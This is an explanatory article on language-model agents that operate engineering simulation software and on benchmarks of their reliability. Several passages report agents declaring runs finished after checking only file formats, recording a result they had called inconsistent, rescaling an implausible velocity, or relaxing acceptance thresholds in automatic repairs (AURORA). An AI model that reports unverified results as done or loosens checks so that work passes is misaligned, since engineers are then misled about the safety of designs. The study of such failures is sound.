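# Language-model agents that run engineering simulation and optimisation software: how reliable they are and when they should hand off to a human

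## How a language model runs engineering software

Engineering simulation software computes how a design will behave before anyone builds it, such as how far a bracket will bend, how hot a circuit board will run or how fast water will drain through a bed of sand. Mathematical optimisers search for the best design or plan within stated limits. Both take an exact description of a problem and return numbers. Engineers have long written these descriptions, run the programs, read the results and corrected the input themselves. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do much of this work by operating the software directly, and a model that does so is called an agent.

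An agent can run a simulation without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. For example, it may apply the wrong load to a bracket or set the wrong air temperature around a circuit board. The simulation program can't detect these mistakes, and the user may see only a tidy report. How far to rely on an agent, and when it should stop and bring in a person, therefore depends heavily on failures that the software's messages don't reveal.

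### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) describes early engineering trials in which the engineer asked a chatbot for code, ran it by hand and copied the error messages back into the conversation. Han and colleagues, who simulate soil as interacting particles, define an agent as a program that runs a language model in a loop with a goal and a set of tools. With an agent, the engineer no longer has to copy the messages back.

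An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, starts the loop by sending the model the user's request and a description of each available tool, including its name, what it does and what its parameters mean. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "run a static analysis on this file". The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then proposes another call or ends the task. The harness also enforces limits such as the retry budget, the number of further attempts it allows after a failure.

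On each pass through the loop, the agent makes up to three decisions: which tool to call, what order to make the calls in, and what values to pass. For a loaded beam, it has to choose a static analysis over a vibration analysis, build the mesh before starting the solver, and enter the size of the load. A mistake in the order often stops the run, because a solver can't analyse a model without a mesh, but a wrong load usually doesn't stop it.

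The same request can also lead to different software calls from one run to the next, because a language model generates text a fragment at a time and picks each fragment from a probability distribution. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) deals with this by dividing the work between the model and verified engineering tools. The model reads documents, plans the work and writes the code that connects one program to another, while the tools carry out the engineering calculations. The solver's arithmetic is then as trustworthy as it was without the agent, but the agent may still set up the wrong calculation.

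### Routes to the software

Agents can control engineering programs in several ways. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of named functions that other software can call. Synopsys (2026), which owns the Ansys simulation products, built an electronics-cooling agent that controls the program Icepak this way, through PyAEDT, an open-source set of Python libraries.

An agent can also write a whole script for the program to execute. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system of cooperating agents that write such scripts to simulate materials atom by atom. Earlier systems often relied on a ready-made function for each simulation procedure, and could run only the procedures that had one. Paimon's agents consult the software's manual and write a new script, so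 they can attempt anything the manual covers, but they may misread it.

A third way for an agent to run the software is through the input deck, the file or files that specify a simulation's geometry, mesh, materials, loads, boundary conditions and solver settings. The agent writes or edits these files, and the harness starts the solver on them. This works even with old programs that have no API.

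The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for describing and calling tools. A developer writes an MCP server for a program once, and any agent that supports the protocol can then use it. The server is often built on the program's existing interface. Han and colleagues mention one that controls the geotechnical package PLAXIS 3D through 19 tools built on the package's scripting interface. Their own server has only seven tools, although PFC, one of the two particle simulators it serves, has thousands of commands. Declaring every command as a tool would have filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. So two of the tools search and browse the manual, and the other five run code and start, check, list and stop long simulations.

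Each route includes some checking. The harness can use a tool's declaration to reject a call with a missing parameter or with a word where a number belongs. The molecular dynamics program LAMMPS, which Paimon uses, can check a script's syntax before the simulation starts. In Park and colleagues' tests of the LAMMPS agent, every submitted script had correct syntax, and the remaining errors were all in what the scripts did.

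### What solvers and optimisers need and return

A finite element solver divides a part into small elements joined at points called nodes. For a simple static problem, it assembles the equation **K u = f**, where **f** is the loads at the nodes, **K** is the stiffness of the part (from its shape, material and supports), and **u** is the unknown displacements. The solver finds **u**, calculates strains and stresses from it, and returns these results with the forces at the supports and a log of warnings and errors. Many finite element solvers, including Abaqus, store numbers without units, so the user must keep the units consistent.

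An optimiser needs an objective to minimise or maximise, constraints that any answer must satisfy, and decision variables, which are the quantities it may change. It returns values for the variables, the value of the objective and a status. The status "infeasible" means that no values satisfy all the constraints. "Optimal" means that, within a numerical tolerance, no better solution exists for the problem as written.

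### Loud and silent errors

Take a steel cantilever, a beam with one end built into a wall and the other end free. It is 1 m long and 50 mm square, and the steel has a stiffness E of 210 GPa. A load P at the tip pushes it down by

PL³/(3EI),

where L is the length and I, the second moment of area, measures how well the cross-section resists bending. For a square of side b, I = b⁴/12, which here comes to 5.21 × 10⁻⁷ m⁴.

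Suppose the user asks for a load of 1,000 pounds-force and the agent enters 1,000 in a model that works in newtons. One pound-force is 4.448 newtons, so the formula gives a deflection of 3.05 mm instead of the correct 13.6 mm. The solver reports no error because it has correctly solved for a beam under 1,000 newtons. The largest bending stress is also too low, at 48 MPa instead of about 213 MPa. Ordinary structural steel yields at around 250 MPa, so the beam appears to have a safety factor of about 5 against yielding when the true factor is about 1.2.

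This is a silent error, meaning that the run completes but gives a plausible, wrong result. A physics check, which tests whether a result obeys physical requirements, would not find it because the force at the wall still balances the force at the tip. A fidelity check, which compares the inputs or results with what the user asked for, would find it at once. This kind of mistake is ordinary; Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, for example, had to deal with changed units in load data at an aerospace manufacturer.

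An optimiser carries such a mistake into its result. If it were set to find the lightest square beam that deflects no more than 5 mm under this load, it would return a side of 44.2 mm with the status "optimal". The correct side is 64.2 mm, and a 44.2 mm beam would sag by about 22 mm in use.

Now suppose the agent had not attached the beam to the wall. Nothing would hold the beam in place, the equations would have no unique solution, and a typical static solver would stop with an error message. A loud error like this takes some time to deal with, but the agent receives the message and can act on it. Han and colleagues rely on this in their design, in which the agent consults the manual when the simulator rejects a command.

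Park and colleagues sort errors into three classes by their effect and how easy they are to detect. A benign error departs from the request without making the physics seriously wrong. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously impossible result, so it may not produce an error message. A silent error gives believable data that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

Their example is the time step of a molecular dynamics simulation, the interval by which the program moves all the atoms forward. The user asks for 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run takes longer but its physics stays valid, so the error is benign. At 3 femtoseconds the simulation finishes but its thermodynamics is wrong, so the error is silent. At 10 femtoseconds the simulation crashes. The silent error is the dangerous one because the user may trust the results, whereas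 a crash shows that something went wrong.

In one test, Park and colleagues asked the LAMMPS agent to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte, with any overall drift of the system removed. In its most basic configuration, the agent instead chose an option that subtracts only the drift of the selected atoms, and only 1% of its scripts passed. Human experts graded five of those runs and found a silent error in every one. The pass rate rose to 66% when a second language model marked the relevant passages of the manual. In a harder task, simulating copper deposition on a surface, five graded runs of a configuration with stronger models had no silent errors and two loud ones, meaning crashes. Park and colleagues consider such crashes recoverable because the agent can detect them.

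A plausible magnitude is also weak evidence that a run succeeded. In one configuration of the full electrolyte workflow, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed it even though they reported a diffusivity (the rate at which the ions spread) within a factor of two of the reference value. Adding a panel of models that votes on each piece of work before the agent may proceed cut that share to 7.5%.

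### Counting successes over repeated runs

Because an agent's choices vary, one good run is weak evidence. Evaluators repeat the task and report one of two quantities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With c successes in n trials, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the usual estimates are

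Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five trials, or 60% of attempts. There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials. Every pick includes at least one success because only two trials failed, so the estimated Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick consists of three successes, so the estimated Pass^3 is 10%. These estimates are rough because they come from only five trials. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 60% would have a Pass@3 of 93.6% and a Pass^3 of 21.6%.

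Park and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure matters. They ran the electrolyte workflow with Paimon ten times for each of three solvents. Of the 30 runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. They then gave the same work to a single agent that held all the instructions and tools at once. It passed 17 times, with one loud error and 12 silent ones. If benign errors count as successes and the solvents are pooled, the formulas give the following values.

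| | Successes | Per attempt | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-trial example | 3 of 5 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| Paimon | 26 of 30 | 87% | 99.9% | 64% |
| Single agent | 17 of 30 | 57% | 93% | 17% |

The two systems have similar Pass@3 scores but very different Pass^3 scores. Park and colleagues caution that they had not fully tuned the single agent, so the gap is weak evidence about single agents in general. Pass@k suits tasks where the user can identify a successful attempt, for example with a test that every wrong answer fails. When errors are silent, the user can't tell which attempt succeeded, and anyone who runs the agent every day needs it to succeed consistently, which Pass^k measures. Some later evaluations of finite element agents report Pass^3 for this reason.

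### Questions, approvals and handoffs

An agent can involve a person in several ways. It can ask a clarifying question to get a missing fact, such as whether a load of 1,000 is in newtons or pounds-force, and then continue the task. It can choose an action, such as running a twelve-hour simulation, and wait for approval before taking it. In a handoff, also called escalation, the agent stops and passes the task or a decision to a person, for example when the results show a beam close to yielding and nobody has specified a safety margin.

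Answering a question, approving a plan and taking over a task require different things of the person. Anyone who knows the unit can answer a question about it in seconds. An approval protects the user only if the reviewer can spot what is wrong with the plan, and a reviewer who reads "load: 1,000 N" has to remember that the figure was in pounds. Whoever takes over a task needs the files, the history of what the agent tried and the reason it stopped. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require engineers to review the plans and sign off the outputs. Han and colleagues also let the person watch the running simulation and step in, and that person makes the final decision to accept a result.

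All of this assumes that something prompts the agent to turn to a person. Paimon's written procedure required the agent to extend a simulation if a straight line fitted the data with an R² below 0.97. Seven of the 30 runs fell slightly short. In three of them, the agent extended the simulation. In another three, it reported the figure without extending the simulation, but warned that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run. Park and colleagues classed these as benign errors. In the last, it reported the figure without a warning, which they classed as a silent error. The agent's instructions did not specify what it should report to the user.

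### Commercial deployment

By late 2026 engineering-software companies had released their first agent products and were testing others with customers. In March Synopsys (2026) introduced the first agentic features of the Ansys suite, one for exploratory use and another still in early customer evaluation. Customers were still evaluating the company's autonomous cooling analysis in July. In October Neural Concept's *MCP Bridge* (2026) let agents connect to Abaqus and to several design and meshing programs that engineers use before running a solver.

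## Valid calls and wrong results in COMSOL, OpenFOAM and PHREEQC

Simulation software can accept a call that sets up the wrong calculation, so researchers who test agents measure both how often the software runs the agent's calls and how often the final result is correct. In early 2025, agents could write mostly valid calls and still solve almost none of the problems. The strongest models of 2026 do far better, but many agents still finish runs with wrong results.

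### COMSOL problems in FEABench

COMSOL Multiphysics is a commercial finite element package that can combine several kinds of physics in one model. In *FEABench*, Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) adapted 15 problems from its tutorials, including heat flow through solid objects, the vibration of a beam and the price of a stock option. They checked by hand that each problem description was complete and that following the steps in COMSOL produced the target value. The language model had to write calls to COMSOL's Java interface that built the geometry, assigned materials, set up the physics, made the mesh, solved the equations and exported the requested number.

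Most attempts failed at some step, so Mudur and colleagues also scored partial progress. Executability is the share of lines that COMSOL runs without an error. Other scores compare the finished model with a reference model. A run has a "valid target" if it exports a number that a second language model judges to be the requested quantity and not a default value. In the strictest test, that number must also be within 10% of the correct value.

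With one worked example to copy from and a single attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an executability of 79%, GPT-4o 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a valid target on one problem, and the other two models had none. Invented names caused some of the errors. COMSOL groups its equations into "physics interfaces", and only 54% of the interfaces that Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to create exist. Listing the real names in the prompt raised that figure to 100%, but executability rose only to 62%. Step-by-step instructions in plain English did not reliably help. Mudur and colleagues suspect that the model copied wording from the instructions into the code. For example, the instructions mention a "Heat Transfer in Solids" interface, which is named HeatTransfer in Java.

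They then built an agent around Gemini 1.5 Pro that generated 20 candidate solutions and spent 20 further steps correcting the best ones. The agent received COMSOL's response to every line of code, and it could look up valid properties and search a library of 768 annotated code snippets. When more than 90% of the lines ran, another model compared the solution with the problem statement and with an initial rough estimate of the answer.

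The agent's executability was 88%, but it produced a valid target on only two of the 15 problems, and only one of those was within 10% of the correct answer. That answer was 18.3 °C, and the agent had exported 20 °C, COMSOL's default temperature. Mudur and colleagues took this as a sign that it had not solved the problem. On that reading, it solved none of the 15. The 10% tolerance did not exclude the default value because 20 is only 9.3% above 18.3, and in kelvins the same error would be only 0.6%.

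The partial scores suggest that the agent had more trouble setting properties than choosing physics features. On average, its code contained 75% of the physics features in the reference solutions, such as a fixed-temperature boundary, but only 24% of the properties that the reference solutions set on those features. A boundary condition in the right place is valid in COMSOL even if its value is left at the default. The test is small and its language models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current agents, but a result computed from a default value can still be mistaken for a correct one.

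### Keeping an OpenFOAM case consistent

OpenFOAM is a free, widely used package for simulating fluid flow. Its input is a folder of text files in three subfolders. The first holds the starting values and boundary conditions, with one file for each field, such as velocity or pressure. The second holds the mesh and the fluid's properties, and the third holds the time step, numerical schemes and solver settings. These files depend on one another. Every boundary in the mesh needs an entry in every field file, and changing the turbulence model, which approximates the effect of eddies, may require extra fields with their own boundary conditions.

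A typical OpenFOAM case has six or seven configuration files and 300 to 600 lines, according to *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark includes FoamBench, a set of 126 cases. Of these, 110 are variations of 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and experts wrote the other 16 from scratch. A run succeeds if its result is physically accurate compared with a reference simulation. Models that wrote the files in one attempt scored close to zero. The best score, 34%, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Foam-Agent, a system that retrieves similar cases for the model to build on and uses a reviewer agent to correct failed runs.

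In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much of this benefit by changing only the prompt. They gave a general coding agent, running the model MiniMax-M2.1, nine of the expert-written cases that resemble tutorials. With its ordinary prompt, the agent reached the required end time in four of the nine runs. They then told it to copy the closest tutorial, change as little as possible and use the log to fix the first error. With these instructions, all nine runs finished, and seven came close to the reference solution.

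The log helps most with mistakes that OpenFOAM can identify. In one run, the agent entered "perfectGas" as the mixture type, which that version of OpenFOAM doesn't support. The error message listed "pureMixture" as the supported option, and one edit fixed the launch.

An agent that copies a tutorial also copies choices that may not suit the new problem. Xiao and colleagues tried four cases in which fluid flows past an obstacle. In two of them, MiniMax-M2.1 produced a mesh without the obstacle. In another, it reused the mesh from a similar tutorial and left the cylinder where the tutorial had it. A flow solver can run on either kind of mesh, because an empty channel and a misplaced cylinder are both valid flow problems. GPT-5.2 ran all four cases to the end and produced plausible flow patterns, so MiniMax-M2.1 itself accounted for much of this weakness.

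### Completed runs and accepted results

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, measured the gap between how many runs finish and how many succeed. They accepted a result only if the whole workflow finished, the solution was numerically sound (stable and converged, for example), and the requested quantities met physical requirements or agreed with a reference simulation. They tested four agent systems, all running the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on FoamBench and on ExtFoamBench, their own set of 100 harder tasks. Those tasks include a rotating pump, a supersonic jet and the flow around a car.

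| Agent system | FoamBench: completed | FoamBench: accepted | ExtFoamBench: completed | ExtFoamBench: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 of 126 | 6 | 8 of 100 | 0 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 of 126 | 5 | 27 of 100 | 0 |
| ChatCFD | 44 of 126 | 21 | 13 of 100 | 0 |
| EasyFoam | 123 of 126 | 52 | 72 of 100 | 6 |

A system that completes more runs does not always produce more acceptable results. On FoamBench, Foam-Agent finished far more runs than ChatCFD, but ChatCFD had four times as many accepted results. EasyFoam finished nearly every run, but more than half of those results were unacceptable.

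On ExtFoamBench, 56 of EasyFoam's runs were numerically sound but failed on the requested quantities. In 51 of them, the agent extracted the right kind of quantity but its value was off, as when bubbles had the wrong shape or flow rates didn't match the reference. A strict tolerance could cause such failures, so Yin and colleagues regraded the results with all quantity tolerances doubled. The other three systems still had no accepted results on ExtFoamBench. Yin and colleagues built both EasyFoam and this harder benchmark, so readers should treat EasyFoam's lead over the other systems with more caution than the difference between its own completed and accepted runs.

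A setting copied from a tutorial can spoil a run without causing an error. In one EasyFoam case, the task required 500 iterations of a flow through a square bend, but the tutorial files contained a rule that stops the solver once its residuals, which measure how far the current solution is from satisfying the equations, fall below a threshold. The solver therefore exited normally after 145 iterations, and part of the requested output was missing. A version of EasyFoam without its repair step detected the conflict but did not change the files. The full version deleted the rule and reran the case, and the result passed every test.

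EasyFoam also records whether each setting was stated in the user's request, derived from it, taken from a permitted default or assumed without confirmation. If an unconfirmed assumption could affect the physics or the requested result, EasyFoam does not start the run until someone clarifies it. This gives the agent a reason to ask a question before there are any solver results to check.

### Fourteen OpenFOAM tasks with four gates

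*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 more recent models on 146 tasks in scientific software. The agents worked on an ordinary desktop, using screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and a terminal. Most tasks allowed 100 steps. Fourteen tasks used OpenFOAM for problems such as flow around a cylinder, natural convection in a heated cavity and flow through a porous block.

Each OpenFOAM task supplied a coarse mesh and a fine mesh of the same problem, and the agent had to deliver the converged solution on both. A grading program then applied four gates:

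- The files must have the right format, match every row to a mesh cell and print at least eight significant digits.
- When the graders restart their own correctly configured solver from the delivered solution, the solution must stay where it is. A solution to some other problem would drift.
- Quantities calculated from the two solutions must converge between the meshes and fall within a reference range on each.
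- The files must show no sign of a shortcut, such as a fine-mesh solution interpolated from the coarse one.

A run that passed all four gates scored 1. Any other run scored 0.0625 for each gate it passed, for a maximum of 0.1875. Each model ran each task once, and 77 of the 168 runs succeeded. The mean score was 47.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 solved all 14 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 13, GPT-5.6 sol solved 11 and Claude Opus 5 solved 10. The other eight models succeeded in 29 of their 112 runs, and one of them, MiniMax M3, solved no tasks.

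The weaker models mostly failed early. In 49 of the 91 failed runs, the solver never reached a first iteration on at least one mesh. Some agents spent their steps reading manuals and their own files, and others never got past a start-up error. The four strongest models failed eight times, always after the solver had run on both meshes. Three of these runs had a setting that contradicted the task, three had an unfinished solution, and two lost digits when exporting a correct solution. Eight runs are too few to give firm proportions, but a user of a strong model is less likely to see a crash and needs to check the results more carefully.

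Across all the models, 20 runs failed because a setting contradicted the task statement. Five diverged and 15 converged to a different solution. In three of the 20, the agent had put settings in a block named "SIMPLEC", which the solver never reads. Kimi K3 chose a numerical scheme called linearUpwindV for the flow over a bump, although the task explicitly excluded it. In its last 24 steps it displayed the file six times, twice with the incorrect line visible, but never flagged it. When the graders replaced that one word and reran the case, it scored 1. Changing a single word or line also produced a score of 1 in eight of the 20 runs.

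The agents checked their work, but often only the size and format of the output. In 18 of the failed runs, they declared the task finished without noticing a wrong setting or a damaged export. They had counted rows and looked at file formats, which can reveal a missing or truncated file but not a wrong number. Checking the values sometimes prevented a failure. For example, Kimi K3 printed the pressure at a reference point on both meshes, found that the fine mesh had kept a setting from the coarse one, and corrected it at step 96 of 100.

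Some failures are less serious than their scores suggest. GPT-5.6 sol solved a turbulent channel flow correctly, then exported it through a converter that prints only six digits. It calculated the average velocity from the exported file and got 17.5451975721 instead of the prescribed 17.5451965375. It didn't act on the difference and stopped with 59 steps unused, scoring 0.125. On another task, the same model noticed the converter's low precision, read OpenFOAM's own files instead and scored 1. Six digits would be enough for most engineering work, but the exported result didn't meet this task's requirements.

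The test set-up also causes some failures that another harness might avoid. Most agents received only a screenshot after each action, so they didn't see syntax errors in their own action code. Each task was run only once, so chance also affects the results. In a similar set of tasks in the flow solver Ansys Fluent, an earlier batch with GPT-6 Astra gave a different outcome on two of the eight tasks that could be compared.

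### A drag of zero

Those Fluent tasks, also 14 in number, include the clearest case of an agent detecting a problem and continuing anyway. In one task, the agent received a finished simulation of flow past a cylinder and had to report the drag (the force of the fluid on the cylinder) and how many iterations Fluent's adjoint solver needs to converge. An adjoint solver calculates how a quantity such as drag would change if the shape changed.

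The agent first has to define the quantity by creating a drag "observable" and selecting the surface on which Fluent should add up the force. The dialog lists the cylinder wall but doesn't select it. If the agent leaves it unselected, the observable has no surface and its value is 0 N. The adjoint solver then has nothing to calculate, and Fluent reports convergence after one iteration instead of the correct 27.

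Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 terra both mistakenly treated the wall as selected. Each then evaluated the observable and got 0 N. Kimi K3 reasoned that the zero suggested the wall wasn't selected, so it reopened the dialog, selected the wall and evaluated the observable again. The result was 1,271.7444 N, matching the drag report stored with the simulation. The adjoint solver converged after 27 iterations, and its run earned full marks in 86 steps.

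GPT-5.6 terra had already calculated a drag of 1,271.7444 N from the stored report before the zero appeared. It described the zero as "not a credible total cylinder drag". The open dialog showed that the wall was not selected, but the agent concluded that the observable was configured correctly and that the flow solution might be at fault. It recalculated the stored drag, got the same value, and started the adjoint solver without resolving the disagreement. The solver stopped after one iteration with every residual at zero. The agent recorded a count of 1, although it had just called that number inconsistent, and ran out of steps while rebuilding the observable. It scored 0.33 for the correct drag.

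Both agents ran a sound physics check and recognised the result as suspicious. The outcome depended on whether the implausible value led the agent to reconsider its reading of its own setup. *OSWorld-Science* found the same weakness in other Fluent runs. In seven runs with a setup or extraction mistake, an impossible or very unlikely value appeared on screen, and no agent traced it to its cause. In one of them, fluid that entered a channel at 1 m/s appeared to reach 16.2 m/s. GPT-5.6 luna divided a peak velocity by ten and continued.

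GPT-5.6 terra had two values for the same force, one of them zero. A harness could compare such values and stop the run when they disagree, so the model that made the mistake would not make that decision. But someone would have to know in advance which two values should match.

### Finding the answer in PHREEQC's output

An agent can also run the right simulation and misread its results. PHREEQC is a free program that calculates the chemistry of water in contact with minerals and gases, for example whether a mineral will dissolve or form scale in a geothermal well. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a numerical answer that PHREEQC can compute. The agent has 24 steps to write an input file, run the program, find the relevant number in the output and save the letter of the matching option.

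The output can run to more than 800,000 characters, so Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of returning it. In the outline version, the agent receives a list of section titles with line numbers and requests specific lines. In the full-text version, it receives the output itself, with the middle cut out if it exceeds 100,000 characters. Everything else is the same, so a difference in accuracy comes from how the agent finds and reads the results.

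| Model | No simulator | Simulator, outline | Simulator, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The simulator made the stronger models much more accurate, and longer reasoning was no substitute for it. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step without the simulator, accuracy rose or fell by at most eight percentage points.

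The three strongest models did slightly better with the outline and used 11 to 57% fewer input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 scored between 7.5 and 9.5 points lower with it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse with the outline than with no simulator, because it often used up its 24 steps looking through the output and never saved an answer. For the last three models, some of the failures happened after PHREEQC had finished.

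With the simulator, every model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 104 correct answers and lost 10 in the outline version, and GPT-5.2 gained 77 and lost 24. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tool access loses some correct answers even when it helps overall. However, guessing may account for much of this loss. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and GPT-5.2 scored 27.5% without the simulator. With it, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 56% of the questions it had previously got right and 53% of those it had got wrong. The two rates are close, as expected if most of its earlier correct answers were lucky. In that case, the losses are better evidence that the chain of calls is unreliable than that the simulator displaced the model's knowledge.

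### Paying for accuracy

Even a correct agent may waste computing time. *SimulCost* (2026) scores agents on both success and the amount of computation their simulations use, across 12 simulators in fluid dynamics, solid mechanics and plasma physics. The agent must choose a parameter value that meets an accuracy requirement with as little computation as possible. In one version it gets a single guess, and in the other it can see the result and try again. The reference is a plain scan, which tries values one after another. The agent tunes one parameter at a time because experts usually isolate problems this way and because it keeps the scan manageable.

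In many two-dimensional flow simulations, doubling the resolution in each direction means four times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so the run takes eight times as much computation. Suppose a scan keeps doubling the resolution until two successive results agree, and the third level is fine enough. The scan needs a fourth run to confirm the third, so in total it uses 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 times as much computation as the coarsest run. An agent that picks the third level at once uses only 64 times as much.

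But that agent has no evidence that its mesh was fine enough. If it had picked the second level, it would have used 8 units and got an inaccurate result, and the solver would have reported no error. To confirm its choice, it would also have to run the fourth level. That would bring the total to 576 units, less than 2% fewer than the scan uses, so nearly all of the saving in this example comes from skipping the check.

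### Choice, order and parameter errors

The table sorts the 91 failed OpenFOAM runs in *OSWorld-Science* by whether the agent chose the wrong tool, made calls in the wrong order or passed the wrong values. It uses the main cause that the benchmark's researchers assigned to each run. Order errors include necessary calls that the agent never reached or cut short. The sorting is approximate, since some solutions were unfinished only because the agent ran a large mesh on a single processor core.

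| Type of error | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 10 | The agent substituted a formula or its own code for the simulation (4), or used an export route that damaged the values (6) |
| Order | 30 | It never launched the solver on one of the meshes (14), gave up before solving both (4), left a solution unfinished (7) or failed to export it (5) |
| Parameter | 46 | Mistakes in the input files stopped every launch on at least one mesh (26), or a setting contradicted the task (20) |
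| None of these | 5 | The agent's input never reached the case |

Order errors are usually easy to notice because something is missing at the end, and a harness can refuse to accept a task until the solver has finished and the files exist. But all ten choice errors produced complete sets of numbers. Of the parameter errors, 26 were easy to notice because they stopped a launch, and 15 let the solver converge to a different solution without any sign of an error.

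The other tests fit the same pattern. The invented interface names in FEABench were choice errors, and COMSOL rejected them. The unselected cylinder wall, the copied stopping rule and the mesh without an obstacle were parameter errors that the software accepted. Taking the wrong number from PHREEQC's output is none of the three types of error, because every call the agent made to the simulator may have been correct.

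## Repairing failed structural analyses in Ansys

When a simulation stops with an error, an agent or its harness can change the input and run it again. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this for Mechanical APDL, an Ansys finite element solver that engineers control with text scripts. The agent turns a plain-language request into a script, runs it and returns images of the results, such as a coloured stress map. Many more runs finished when a language model made the repairs than when fixed rules did. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about whether the finished analyses were correct.

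### The recovery ladder

CAX-Agent is designed to respond to a failed run at four levels, which Lin and colleagues call a recovery ladder. The harness first applies fixed rules that edit the script without a language model. If they don't work, the model reads the error log and writes a new script. If that also fails, the harness gives the model more context, and as a last resort it brings in a person.

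There are four rules, each triggered by a pattern in the error log:

| Failure | Edit to the script |
|---|---|
| The mesh fails | Double the element size and fall back to free meshing, which doesn't need a regular pattern of elements |
| The solution doesn't converge | Apply the load in several smaller steps and let the solver adjust their size |
| The element type causes an error | Substitute a compatible element type |
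| Results are missing | Read the results from the last load step available |

Smaller load steps normally don't change the problem being solved, because the final load is the same. The other edits can change the answer. With the simplest elements, doubling the element size roughly doubles the error in a smooth stress field. If an analysis should apply a load in ten equal steps but stops after six, the rule for missing results could report the stress at 60% of the load. Lin and colleagues don't report such a case, but a repair of this kind would replace a visible failure with a wrong result that gives no warning.

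In another agent system, which simulates air and ground vehicles together and is described in *AURORA* (2026), some automatic repairs changed the original task by relaxing the thresholds for accepting a result. A harness can reduce this risk by restricting repairs to local edits, as the one in *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) does.

An OpenFOAM experiment suggests that adding context can help, an effect Lin and colleagues did not test. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a general coding harness on the 110 tutorial-based cases of FoamBench. The model solved 89 without tutorials, 102 when it could open them and 106 when it had to read the relevant one. It also solved all 12 finite element problems with or without tutorials, so extra context probably helps only when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

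An agent that can't repair a failed analysis can fall back on a template instead of a person. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds Abaqus models from engineering drawings. If its retries run out, a fixed template converts what the agent read from the drawing into a script designed to run every time. The agent never needed the template in the paper's tests. However, a template can't correct a misread drawing, and VFEAgent scored only 0.60 out of 1 for detecting supports and other boundary conditions. A person who took over might check the drawing again, whereas the template would carry any misreading into the finished analysis.

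### Why the harness holds the retry budget

In CAX-Agent, the model proposes each repair, but the harness counts the attempts and controls when they end. This keeps the model from retrying forever or stopping too soon. If the model tries to finish after a failed simulation, the harness prompts it, up to three times, to read the log, diagnose the failure and write a new script.

A model can misjudge its own progress. In one of the Fluent tasks in *OSWorld-Science*, GPT-6 Astra finished the setup by step 54, then spent its remaining 46 steps re-checking it without starting the calculation. It had access to only its last five steps, so it lost track of earlier work. A retry count kept by the harness doesn't depend on which steps the model can still access. It also sets a definite point for a handoff, because the harness can call a person once the retries run out.

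Lin and colleagues describe the process with a short formula. If *G*₀ is the first script and *e*ₜ is the error log from the *t*-th failed run, the next script is

*G*ₜ = π(*G*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ),

where π is the repair method, either a set of rules or a language model. The loop ends when a run succeeds or the harness has executed *B* scripts, including the first.

Other systems set very different limits. The OpenFOAM agent in *IteraSim RAG* (2026) gets ten correction cycles, half as many as Foam-Agent. When Shi and Zhang varied the number of OpenFOAM calls allowed per case, the success rate rose from 71.8% with two calls to 77.3% with three, 90.0% with five and 96.4% with ten. Some of this increase came from cases that needed extra calls for setup rather than repairs. Success required the computed flow to match a reference solution, so the extra calls produced more correct results as well as more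 finished runs.

### Three strategies in 450 runs

Lin and colleagues gave CAX-Agent 50 tasks involving simple parts such as beams, plates and cylinders. The tasks comprised 35 static analyses, ten vibration analyses and five steady heat-flow analyses. They kept the tasks easy so that differences in the results would come mainly from the repair method. They used the same solver and the same two language models throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the more capable model.

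The researchers ran every task three times with each of three strategies, for 450 runs in total. One strategy made no repairs, another used only the four rules, and the third used only the model. Two people who didn't know which strategy had been used then scored each run from 0 to 4 by judging whether its output image was correct and complete.

| Strategy | Executions allowed (*B*) | Completed runs | Mean human score | Tasks that failed in most repeats |
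|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1 | 104 of 150 (69.3%) | 2.74 | 14 of 50 |
| Rules only | 2 | 116 of 150 (77.3%) | 3.17 | 10 of 50 |
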